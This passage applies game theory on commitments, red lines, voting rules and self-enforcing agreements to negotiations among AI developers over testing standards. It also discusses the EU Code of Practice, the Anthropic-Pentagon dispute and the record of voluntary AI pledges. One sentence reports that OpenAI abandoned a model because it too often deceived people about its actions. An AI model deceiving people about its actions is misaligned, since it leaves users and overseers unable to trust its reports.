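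The more a party demands, the harder it is for that party to pretend to be stubborn convincingly. If F demands 0.8, A would get only 0.2 by conceding, so A loses little by waiting and will wait even if F is unlikely to give in soon. Since pretenders in F's position give in slowly, F's refusal to move is weak evidence that it is really stubborn. A's credibility grows twice as fast as F's, and in equilibrium F gives in immediately more than three quarters of the time. A now expects about 0.51, while an F that is only pretending still expects 0.4.

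An opponent's attractive outside option can make such pretending useless. Miettinen and Perea cite work by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showing that outside options may completely remove the effect of a reputation for stubbornness. A party that believes it faces a stubborn opponent may leave, and then the pretender gets nothing from the negotiation. A developer that can release models under its own safety framework has such an option, so F might lose A altogether by imitating a negotiator who never compromises.

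### When both sides have an audience

Muthoo's model and Dutta's later ones can't easily explain why two leaders would make their supporters promises that can't both be kept. The political scientists Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) proposed that if backing down would do both negotiators similar political damage, each makes a high public demand to get better terms, and no agreement can satisfy both demands.

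Suppose a public demand for 0.6 succeeds against an opponent who has said nothing. If both parties demand 0.6, they settle on half and each loses 0.05 in standing with its supporters, which leaves 0.45. Each would have had 0.5 if both had stayed quiet, but only 0.4 if it alone had stayed quiet, so both make the demand.

The talks succeed here, unlike in the table where both sides demand everything, but both negotiators look as if they lost. If voters and staff care as little about broken promises as some of the historical research suggests, that loss will be small, and so will the advantage that tempted the negotiators to make their demands.

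### Concessions that set a precedent

Frontier developers will probably renegotiate any testing standard as their models change. A party that makes a concession may then lose more than it seems to, because the concession becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Suppose a yearly agreement is worth 0.5 to each of two parties, and one of them accepts 0.4 this year. If the new terms last for ten years, that party loses 1 in total. If it had refused and gone a year without an agreement, it would have lost only 0.5.

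This worry motivates Pei's model. In every period, each of two players can either give up a little payoff to commit to a share of at least half, or stay flexible. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last successful division.

Pei found that the fear of bad precedents can lead to moderation as well as deadlock. If the players' own actions don't affect the status quo, no player ever commits to demanding less than everything. When past agreements do become the status quo, there are equilibria in which both players commit to demanding half in almost every period, as long as they are patient and the burden of committing is small. Each commits to half because, if it stayed flexible to avoid that burden, the other could take everything and make that the new status quo.

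Pei also describes an equilibrium in which, once one player has secured the whole surplus as its status quo share, both players mostly demand everything and end up with almost nothing. The model therefore gives developers a reason to refuse small concessions, but it doesn't imply that they will settle on fair terms.

A company that wants a longer testing period may have reason to object to the 30-day limit in the American early-access arrangement, even if 30 days is better than nothing, because later negotiators could treat that as the normal length.

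### Two committed players in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested what happens when both sides can commit at once. Each of their 288 participants played one of three versions of the game for 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a different opponent each round. As before, if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

In the version with simultaneous commitments, a selfish proposer should not commit, because it can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. Knowing this, the responder should commit to €10. But nearly all players in both roles learned to commit to €5 or €6. By the final round, the commitments of proposers and responders were statistically indistinguishable.

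The players clashed more often at first, but agreement became about two percentage points more likely with each round. By the end, deals were about 26 percentage points more common than in the game without commitments. Responders asked for slightly less than when only they could commit, with a difference of about €0.34 by the end. They also earned about €0.32 less per round on average, mostly because of differences in the first half.

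This is much better than the theory of cheap commitments would lead us to expect. One reason may be that the commitments were free, so nobody had to pay to insist on half. They also always worked, which removed the uncertainty that Crawford's result depends on. The players also had an obvious number to agree on and plenty of practice, whereas A and F don't know each other's limits, so they can't easily identify the halfway point, and they may have only one chance to get it right.

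The 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues is less encouraging. There too, the proposer could commit, and the researchers varied whether the responder found out before choosing its own commitment. Responders behaved the same either way. Chlaß and Miettinen take this to mean that the risk of deadlock didn't influence how those participants bargained. In their own experiment, responders did change their commitments when proposers gained the power to commit.

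### The case for a closed door

If public demands create the problem, negotiators could agree not to make any. Leventoglu and Tarar, like Schelling, saw the risk of deadlock as a reason for secret negotiations.

The political scientist David Stasavage (2004) added another reason. People often can't tell whether their representative is on their side. In open talks, a representative can show loyalty by taking a very aggressive position, even if he privately thinks a compromise would serve them better. This posturing makes a breakdown more likely. F's chief executive might insist on 10 weeks mainly to reassure F's staff, and would have less reason to do so in a meeting they couldn't observe.

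Roger Fisher and William Ury made a related argument in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a popular guide to negotiation. They advised negotiators to discuss their interests, meaning what they need and why, instead of defending positions. The more someone defends a position, the more their pride depends on it. One of their examples is the Kennedy-era talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States insisted on at least ten. The talks broke down over these numbers, although nobody had settled whether an inspection meant one person looking around for a day or a hundred people investigating for a month.

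"Ten weeks of testing" is similarly ambiguous. A might accept it if two testers used an automated system, and reject it if fifty wanted access to the model's internal workings. F might prefer six weeks with the fifty to ten with the two. Developers are more likely to notice this kind of trade if they discuss what testers will do before announcing a number. But even after A and F agree on what happens in a week of testing, they still have to choose the number of weeks, and A still wants fewer.

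The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret. James Madison said decades later that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if the debates had been public. He explained that members changed their minds as they argued, and that those who had taken a public stand would have felt obliged to defend it. Madison was defending his own work, and his claim can't be tested. But his explanation is close to Fisher and Ury's, and it applies even when nobody planned to make a commitment.

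One objection to secrecy is that it removes accountability. In Stasavage's account, closed meetings stop loyal representatives from posturing but also let disloyal ones trade away the public's interests. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed on four weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company that publicly calls for stricter testing had argued for it in the meeting. Developers outside the talks would have even more reason to share Aidan Gomez's suspicion of a cartel. An antitrust regulator would probably also want to know what competitors were saying to each other about delaying their products.

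Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Everyone may be better off if nobody makes a public demand, but a company can still gain an advantage by leaking its own red line while the others stay silent. The Information's reports on the standards body show that people close to the talks were willing to speak to journalists, although it isn't clear that any of them were trying to bind a company to a position.

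Negotiators can keep the talks private and still make the result public. The American delegates published their draft constitution, and elected state conventions then debated whether to ratify it. A standards body could similarly publish its proposed rules and the reasons for them, and give outside experts and excluded developers time to object before the rules take effect. Publishing a record of who demanded what would give the public more information, but some negotiators would posture if they knew in advance that it would be published.

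## Red lines under consensus and majority rules

Meeting in private makes a red line harder to use. The voting rule also matters because it determines what happens to a party that won't move. Under a *unanimity rule*, every party must accept an agreement, so a single *holdout*, a party that withholds consent to get better terms, can block it. If only five of six parties must accept, the other five can go ahead without the holdout.

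In the six-developer example, a standard that needs all six to agree has to be between 4 and 12 weeks. If five are enough, any period from 3 to 14 weeks could pass, since only F rejects 3 weeks and only A rejects 14. If four are enough, the range is 2 to 16 weeks. F's announcement that it will accept nothing under 10 weeks has much less influence when its agreement isn't required. If the others like 8 weeks, they can adopt that and let F decide whether to join.

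### Many parties and one fixed total

Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, compared voting rules when any number of parties can commit at once. In their model, $n$ parties divide a fixed total worth 1. Each round has the same steps:

1. Every party declares the smallest share it will accept.
2. Each declaration binds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Otherwise the party has a loophole and is free for that round. Everyone can see who is bound.
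3. One party, picked at random, proposes a division.
4. The proposal passes if at least $q$ parties vote for it, including the proposer. A bound party must reject anything below its declared share.
5. If the proposal fails, a new round begins with new declarations, and delay reduces the value of any deal by a factor $\delta$.

A free party accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects from waiting. Suppose there are six parties and $\delta = 0.9$, so each failed round destroys a tenth of the gains. If the parties always agreed at once, each would expect a sixth of the total, or about 0.167, and waiting one round would be worth 0.15.

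### When five votes out of six are enough

Suppose a proposal needs five votes and all six parties have committed to accept no less than 0.18. The proposer needs only four of the other five, so it leaves one out and gives it nothing. F can avoid this by lowering its demand to 0.179, which puts it among the four lowest. The others can then undercut F in the same way. The bidding stops at 0.15, because a party would rather wait than accept less.

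When a proposal can pass without every party's vote, a party that insists on a large share only makes itself a less attractive partner. Miettinen and Vanberg show that under any rule short of unanimity, no party in equilibrium commits to demanding more than waiting is worth to it, and the first proposal passes. This holds even if the rule requires every vote but one.

The parties reach agreement quickly, but their shares are unequal. With a five-vote rule, the proposer keeps 0.40, four parties get 0.15 each, and the sixth gets nothing. With a four-vote rule, the proposer keeps 0.55 and two parties get nothing. Each party is equally likely to be the proposer, so each expects a sixth of the total before the round begins, but that may not satisfy a developer that ends up with nothing.

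### Why unanimity invites large demands

If every vote is necessary, nobody can leave out a party that demands a large share. The parties could still agree at once if each committed to exactly a sixth (0.167). But whenever one of them has a loophole in its commitment, it will accept 0.15, and the proposer keeps the difference of about 0.017.

F can try to take that difference by demanding 0.183. The higher demand matters only if F's commitment binds. If all five others are also bound, the proposal fails and F gets 0.15 instead of 0.167. If at least one of the five is free, F gains 0.017, except when F is the proposer and would have received that amount anyway. With $p = 0.5$ and F's commitment binding, F loses 3 percent of the time and gains 81 percent of the time, so it should raise its demand, as should the others.

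In general, raising the demand doesn't pay if

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\left(1-p^{\,n-1}\right) \le p^{\,n-1}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p \ge \left(\frac{n-1}{2n-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}.$$

Below this threshold, every equilibrium in which the parties repeat the same strategies each round carries some risk of delay. The threshold rises with the number of parties, because in a larger group at least one party is more likely to have a loophole worth exploiting. Even if red lines hold 90 percent of the time, equal demands are stable only with eight or fewer parties.

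Unanimity also always allows a much worse equilibrium, in which each party bets that everyone else's commitment will fail. With six parties and $p = 0.5$, each demands about 0.59. A deal is possible only if no more than one party is bound, which has an 11 percent chance. If one is bound, it gets 0.59 and the other five get 0.08 each, which is what waiting is worth to them. If none is bound, the proposer gets 0.59.

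F can't improve on this by demanding less. To make a deal possible when one other party is also bound, F would have to leave 0.59 for that party and 0.08 for each of the four that are free. F would then get only 0.08, which is no better than waiting for the next round, and would give up its chance of winning 0.59.

Let $a$ be the chance of a deal in any one round. The total value $V$ that the parties can expect is a deal now with probability $a$, and otherwise the same prospect one round later:

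$$V = a + (1-a)\,\delta V = \frac{a}{1-\delta(1-a)}, \qquad a = (1-p)^{n-1}\bigl(1+(n-1)p\bigr).$$

The table compares groups of different sizes. Its last two columns assume $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.9$ and the most aggressive demands.

| Parties | Lowest $p$ at which equal demands are stable | Average number of rounds | Share of the value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 2 | 91% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 9 | 55% |
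| 10 | 0.92 | 93 | 10% |

How much the six parties can lose depends on how well red lines bind. If $p$ is only 0.1, some delay is unavoidable, but the parties keep 99 percent of the value even in the most aggressive equilibrium. If $p$ is 0.9, they can agree at once on equal shares, or they can all make extreme demands and lose more than 99.9 percent of the value. Strong commitment devices therefore make unanimity risky, because the outcome depends on which of these the parties expect from each other.

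### Would more frequent meetings help?

Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that holding rounds more often might reduce the damage. Suppose each commitment fails about once a year on average, for example because new evidence undermines the argument for it. It then has a 61 percent chance of surviving six months, which is too low for equal demands to be stable among six parties, and a 92 percent chance of surviving one month, which is high enough. With monthly rounds, F would gain little by betting that somebody's commitment will fail before the next vote.

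But frequent meetings don't rule out extreme demands. In the worst equilibrium, a deal requires five commitments to fail in the same round. That becomes very unlikely as the gap between rounds shrinks, so the equilibrium's value falls toward zero. In a milder equilibrium, a deal needs just one loophole. If six parties each find one about once a year and discount the future at 10 percent a year, they keep about 98 percent of the value. A larger group does slightly better in this case because its first loophole arrives sooner.

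The suggestion also assumes that parties can renew their red lines before every meeting. This may be harder than the model implies for a chief executive who has to give a speech each month to maintain a red line.

### What the model leaves out

The parties in the model divide a fixed total. In talks about testing, they can also make the total larger, for instance by agreeing on better tests. The testing period is also the same for everyone unless the standard treats parties differently. F can't have 10 weeks while A has 6, so the proposer can't win five votes by offering each party different terms.

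In the model, commitments last for only one round, whereas a company's published framework or a law may last for years. The model also assumes that commitments fail independently, but one serious accident could give every developer a reason to reconsider at the same time, which might produce the several simultaneous loopholes a deal needs.

The more important omission is the harm that parties to an agreement and those left out can do to each other. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that a majority can impose costs on members that voted no, and that unanimity protects against this. But they study only the "decision costs" of delay and not these "external costs", terms they borrow from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. A developer outside the standard could also hurt the five inside by releasing a dangerous model.

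A rule that lets five parties go ahead without the sixth may not help if the sixth is a *pivotal party*, meaning that the agreement would collapse without it. Suppose that F has the most capable AI model and B, C and D will sign only if F does. F then has a veto even under majority rule. In the negotiation model, by contrast, any party can replace any other.

The paper gives two suggestive historical examples of a member objecting under a consensus rule. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline on access to medicines because one member prevented consensus. In 2022, Turkey's president publicly objected to Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which observers read as an attempt to extract concessions from other members. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024.

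Miettinen and Vanberg also point out that decisions in the WTO and the EU stalled after both admitted more members. That fits their result, but new members also bring new reservation values, which can narrow the bargaining range even if nobody draws a red line.

They suggest that the EU could require all votes but one instead of extending its existing majority rules. A single government could then no longer block a decision, and each government would be less likely to be outvoted than under the existing majority rules. In a 2020 survey of diplomats that they cite, only six member states supported wider use of those rules.

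### Tough players in the laboratory

*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) reports an experiment in which groups of three divided 100 tokens. One player made a proposal, and all three voted. After each failed proposal there was a one-in-three chance that the talks would end, in which case each player received a fixed number of tokens that everyone knew in advance. The 240 participants played 30 games each. Half of them needed unanimous agreement and half needed two votes.

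Players in this experiment could not make commitments. A "tough" player was one who would get more if the talks ended, and so had a higher reservation value.

| Tokens if talks end | First proposals passed: unanimity | First proposals passed: majority | Toughest player's average: unanimity | Toughest player's average: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 46% | 77% | – | – |
| 0, 20, 40 | 30% | 78% | 44.2 | 30.4 |
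| 0, 0, 60 | 38% | 79% | 58.7 | 28.5 |

Being tough was an advantage under unanimity. In the most unequal game, the tough player averaged 58.7 tokens and the other two 12.3 each. Under majority rule, the tough player averaged less than the others, who got 33.1 each. Proposers often left the tough player out. When one of the two players with nothing to fall back on made the proposal, that player offered tokens to the other weak player 94 percent of the time and to the tough one only 41 percent.

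The penalty for toughness under majority rule was smaller than the theory predicted and statistically clear only in the most unequal game. Many proposers included everyone even though they needed only one other vote. Under unanimity, the tough player received 58.7 tokens, slightly less than the 60 it would have received if the talks had ended. Other players offered it 51 on average, perhaps because a larger offer seemed unfair.

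The theory also predicted that first proposals would always pass under either rule. Miller and colleagues think unanimity caused more delay partly because players lost less when they made mistakes. In the game where everyone had 20 tokens to fall back on, an equal split under unanimity gave each player only about 7 tokens more than they could expect from continuing to bargain. Under majority rule, two players who split the money evenly each got about 22 tokens more, so they had more to lose by haggling.

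In the unequal games, groups that needed unanimity ended up with about 84 tokens in total, compared with 95 for groups that needed a majority. This supports the idea that unanimity is slower and rewards toughness, but the games didn't test what happens when players choose their own red lines. Miller and colleagues suspect that if players didn't know each other's fallback, unanimity would encourage them to act tougher than they are. Developers don't know each other's fallback, since A can't check whether F would really prefer no standard to an 8-week one.

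### A reputation with several opponents

A party that pretends to be stubborn can win concessions from a single opponent, but it is easier to leave out when that opponent can deal with others instead. Compte and Jehiel's result on outside options also applies here. Ma (2023) studied three players under majority rule, any of whom might be truly stubborn. Miettinen and Vanberg report that Ma's model has an equilibrium without wasteful delay, in which a player that seems more stubborn doesn't always do better.

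*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies one party that negotiates separately with two opponents at the same time. Suppose F is negotiating two equally valuable agreements, one with A and one with B. In each, the side that gives in gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.6. As in the Abreu and Gul model, each company might be truly stubborn. The others put the chance at 10 percent for F, 40 percent for A and 5 percent for B.

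If nobody could observe the other negotiation, F would look weak beside A but strong beside B. B would give in immediately half the time. F could expect 0.4 from A and 0.5 from B, for a total of 0.9.

If everyone can see both negotiations, F can't give in to A and still hold out against B, because giving in to A would prove that F was only pretending to be stubborn. In the unique equilibrium, F gives in to both at the start 29 percent of the time. F's total payoff falls to 0.8, and B's rises from 0.40 to about 0.46. B, the weakest of the three, gains because F is also negotiating with A, a stronger opponent.

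This contradicts Schelling's argument that a union with dozens of negotiations can commit itself more credibly than an employer with one, though both could be right in different cases. In Schelling's account, the other negotiations make conceding more damaging for the union, so it may become unwilling to concede at all. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, the chance that F is truly stubborn is fixed from the start, and F can only try to look more stubborn. Even in this model, linked negotiations don't hurt F if its initial reputation is at least as strong as either opponent's.

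A partly secret negotiation can be worse for F than a public one. If B learns only that F and A have settled, it can't tell which of them gave in, but it now knows that F may have. In this version, F sometimes gives in at the start even if all three companies begin with equal reputations, which benefits A and B. F can do worse than in two separate negotiations even if it begins with the strongest reputation of the three. If a developer signs a private agreement in Washington, negotiators in Brussels may therefore expect it to be flexible there too.

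### What "consensus" means

The word "consensus" covers several different decision rules. The standards organisations ISO and IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. ISO and IEC state that consensus need not imply unanimity.

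Under ISO's rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote, eight votes against are enough to block the draft, but a single objection is not. At an earlier stage, committee leaders judge whether there is consensus, and if in doubt they can treat a two-thirds majority as enough.

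National standards bodies cast these votes, so a developer that wants to block a draft has to persuade several countries. It might also persuade committee leaders that its objection is "sustained opposition" from an "important part" of the industry. A public red line could help it make that argument, and the duty to reconcile opposing views gives it time to do so. ISO's rule therefore gives a holdout less power than unanimity would, but probably more than the vote count alone would give it.

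Diplomats often use "consensus" strictly, to mean that no member objects. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one determined objector can prevent a decision. In December 2024, supporters of faster progress went instead to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against the resolution and couldn't block it, but the resolution doesn't oblige Russia to do anything.

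Voluntary AI agreements mostly use yet another rule, in which each party decides only for itself.

| Venue | What a decision needs | What one holdout can do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention | No formal objection | Block it |
| ISO and IEC draft standard | Two thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | Delay it, or recruit other objectors |
| UN General Assembly resolution | A majority of votes | Vote no and ignore it |
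| Open pledge, such as the 2026 Paris call | Nobody's consent except the signatory's own | Stay out |

The planned standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could combine these rules. Two members might be able to outvote the third, but the third could still leave if membership is voluntary. A majority vote would then bind it only while it valued membership more than the freedom to ignore the rule. If its departure would end the body, the others would have to treat the vote as if it required unanimity.

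### The EU's Code of Practice

No developer had a veto over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants, including developers. The code gives companies that offer general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to demonstrate that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

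Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed, and the code took effect. At least in this case, a large company's public refusal didn't prevent an agreement among its rivals.

The episode isn't a clean test of exclusion, though, because Kaplan's announcement came eight days after the final text, when there was little left to win. It may have simply reflected a decision that signing wasn't worth it, or it may have been a message to the people who will write the next version. Companies had also lobbied during the drafting, and the public refusal alone doesn't show what they gained from that lobbying.

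Meta's exclusion was also only partial. The Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, so Meta has to show compliance in some other way. Staying out was therefore less attractive than it would be under a purely voluntary standard, where Meta would have no duties. The Act probably attracted more signatures than the fear of being left out did, because signing gave companies a simpler way to meet duties they already had.

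The code came in separate chapters, which allowed Elon Musk's xAI to sign the one on safety and security and reject the other two. It said other parts of the code would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Like Meta, it must show by other means that it meets the duties in the chapters it rejected.

Chapters that parties can sign separately reduce the damage from a red line on one subject. If the six developers put testing periods and incident reporting into one document, A might refuse both because it dislikes the testing period. With separate chapters, A can still sign up to report incidents. But each developer can also pick the parts that burden it least, which makes it harder to trade a concession in one chapter for a gain in another.

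### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer that can choose between suppliers is much like a proposer that needs only some of the votes. The US Defense Department had agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Telegraph India's *‘Unprecedented and unlawful’*. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on "any lawful use" and said the law, rather than a private company, would decide how to defend the country.

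Anthropic's position passed several of Schelling's tests. It was public, fairly specific and based on a principle. The company argued in its later lawsuit, quoted in WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), that allowing such uses would be inconsistent with its "founding purpose and public commitments". Retreating would presumably have angered some of its staff. Months of talks and a meeting between Amodei and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, failed to produce a compromise.

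On 27 February 2026, Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's network. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer whose models officials could use on classified networks, but WXXI News reported that the Pentagon said, after the dispute began, that it had cleared OpenAI and xAI too. Anthropic was no longer pivotal, if it ever had been, and it kept its red line but lost the contract.

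So far this fits the majority-rule model, in which a proposer leaves out the partner that demands the most. The model also predicts that the remaining suppliers will lower their demands to avoid being left out too, and the evidence for this is mixed. Sam Altman said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's principles on human oversight of weapons and opposition to mass surveillance. But according to TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation*, the wording of OpenAI's contract would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared, and OpenAI quickly had to revise it. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal, saying that these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got".

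OpenAI therefore won the business partly by accepting looser terms, but its own audience limited how loose they could be. The model has no such limit, because nobody in it punishes a party for asking too little. Anthropic's refusal may also have helped OpenAI get better wording, by making the issue so prominent that critics examined the contract. Nobody can check this without knowing what the Pentagon would have accepted if Anthropic had stayed quiet.

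In the model, a party that the proposer leaves out in one round gets nothing from that deal but keeps what it had before. The government's supply-chain label went further than the model allows, because it restricted what Pentagon contractors could do with Claude and so threatened Anthropic's other business too. Amodei said the label was narrow and that companies could still use Claude on projects unrelated to the Pentagon. Even so, a customer that can damage a supplier's outside option can make a red line much more expensive to keep.

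Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for protected speech. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklist on 27 August, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that she called the government's conduct retaliation. Her order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company. The ruling protects a company's outside option when it refuses a government contract, but competitors willing to take the contract can still do so.

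This makes red lines somewhat safer for other American suppliers, but no more likely to win concessions. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, turn to less capable models, or try to force the companies to comply. Because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, Anthropic's commitment gave the company little bargaining power without similar commitments from its rivals.

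## Agreements that cannot be enforced

Anthropic's red line did not change the Pentagon's position because the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. But developers that want a common safety standard can't replace a company that refuses to sign, because its models stay on the market anyway.

Public red lines also can't make a member keep its word. If A agrees to the 10 weeks of testing F demands under a voluntary standard, it can test for 5 weeks and describe the rest as "ongoing monitoring", or leave the agreement the following spring. F may then have staked its reputation on weeks of testing that never take place.

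Weak enforcement makes it easier to reach a deal, because few companies will fight hard over a promise that everyone expects to lapse. Fearon pointed out in 1998 that parties have more reason to hold out for good terms when they expect an agreement to last, since they will live with the result for years.

### A standard that three developers keep

Suppose the six developers have written a standard, and each only has to decide whether to comply. Each developer that complies makes accidents rarer, which is worth $b$ to every developer, itself included, but it loses $2.5b$ through testing and delays. If $k$ developers comply, each of them gets $(k-2.5)b$ and each of the others gets $kb$.

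| Developers complying | Each complier gets | Each of the others gets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5b | b | 3.5b |
| 2 | −0.5b | 2b | 7b |
| 3 | 0.5b | 3b | 10.5b |
| 4 | 1.5b | 4b | 14b |
| 5 | 2.5b | 5b | 17.5b |
| 6 | 3.5b | – | 21b |

The six do best if they all comply, but any one of them saves 1.5b if it stops complying while the others continue. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes competition between AI companies as this kind of collective action problem.

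Whether a member leaves depends on what the others would do next. In a group of three, each member gains 0.5b. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5b by continuing to comply, so they would stop, and the one that left would gain nothing. Each member therefore stays. In a group of four, each member gains 1.5b but would get 3b by leaving, because the remaining three would still find it worthwhile to comply, so one leaves. Groups of five and six lose members for the same reason.

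A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each member prefers to keep even though nobody can force them to. Only an agreement among three members is self-enforcing here. It achieves half of the possible gains, and each outsider gets six times as much as a member.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty on shared pollution can keep many members only when full cooperation would gain them little more than acting separately.

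The developers' game has the same property. In general, the stable group is the smallest one whose members gain by complying. If compliance cost 5.5b, the agreement would need all six developers and keep them all, but each would gain only 0.5b. If compliance cost 1.5b, universal compliance would be worth 27b in total, but the stable group would have only two members and the six developers would get only 9b in total.

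Even the group of three is fragile, because outsiders may respond to their rivals' caution by rushing, which would undo some of the benefit. If they undid a fifth of it, three members would produce 2.4b for each developer at a cost of 2.5b, and the agreement would collapse.

### Do the leaders need an agreement?

These results change if some rewards go only to companies that comply. A developer would comply whatever the others did if such rewards were worth more than 1.5b to it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the substances it controls with countries outside the treaty. A government could similarly buy AI models only from companies that meet a standard.

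David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks AI companies already have an incentive to slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. He argued that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier, that they would be liable for enormous damages if a model caused a serious cyberattack, and that customers want reliable models.

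If he is right about liability and customers, slowing down is good business, and the game above overstates how much a company loses by doing it. But the companies seem to disagree. In July the leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. They would benefit from exaggerating that pressure if they wanted an exemption from competition law.

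The companies' behaviour gives Sacks some support. OpenAI abandoned a new model in September because it too often deceived people about its actions, and Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run in November. Neither waited for a rival to do the same. But these delays may be much shorter than the companies would choose if their competitors also waited.

### When a threat to stay out works

Suppose B, C and D comply, and F says it will stay out unless they let it follow a lighter version of the standard. The threat doesn't endanger the agreement, because B, C and D gain from complying even without F. No lighter version would tempt F either, because each tenth of the standard it follows costs it 0.25b and returns only 0.1b. If F complied fully, the other three would together gain 3b and F would lose 1.5b, so they could afford to pay F for its loss. But such a payment would risk an antitrust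 case.

F's threat is much stronger if F is pivotal. Suppose only C and D are ready to comply, and the other three developers have firmly refused. F could then insist on following just 60 percent of the standard. C and D would each get 0.1b, which is still better than no agreement, and F would get 1.1b instead of 0.5b. If C also made this demand, D would lose by complying, and the agreement would fail.

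F is also no longer pivotal if another company would take its place. If F left the group of three, A might join to preserve the agreement, since a member's 0.5b is better than nothing. F would then receive 3b as an outsider.

The most valuable public commitment in this game is therefore a promise never to sign. The first three developers to make that promise convincingly leave the other three to maintain the standard. If a fourth does so too, there is no standard, and all six get nothing.

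Real developers are less interchangeable than these six. The company with the most capable model may be pivotal in any group, because the others gain little by being careful if that company is careless. A small developer that threatens to stay out has less influence, unless others fear that it will soon catch up.

### Keeping an easy promise

Companies often keep their voluntary promises, but this doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant, because they may mainly promise what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, in response to scholars who had observed that governments obey most treaties without any threat of punishment.

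An agreement is deep if it moves its members far from what they would otherwise have done. Members of a deep agreement gain more by cheating, so it needs harsher punishments to survive. Suppose a developer would test its models for 4 weeks without any standard. If it signs a 3-week standard, it will comply perfectly without changing anything. If it signs a 10-week standard and tests for 7, it breaks its promise, but its models get 3 more weeks of testing than they would have without it.

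The record of earlier AI pledges is hard to interpret. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July and eight more in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The commitments included testing models internally and externally, sharing information about risks and developing ways to detect AI-generated content. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted at the time that the first seven companies might already be following most of the guidelines.

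In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average was only 17 percent for the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

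Those scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero. The scores also can't separate the effect of the pledge from what companies would have done without it. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* made the same point in late 2024, while citing evidence of some progress on testing and cybersecurity. After Trump won the election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

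The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were deeper, at least on paper. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

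Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, which was the part of the commitment that anyone could check. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, so they could hardly break their promise to stop at a threshold.

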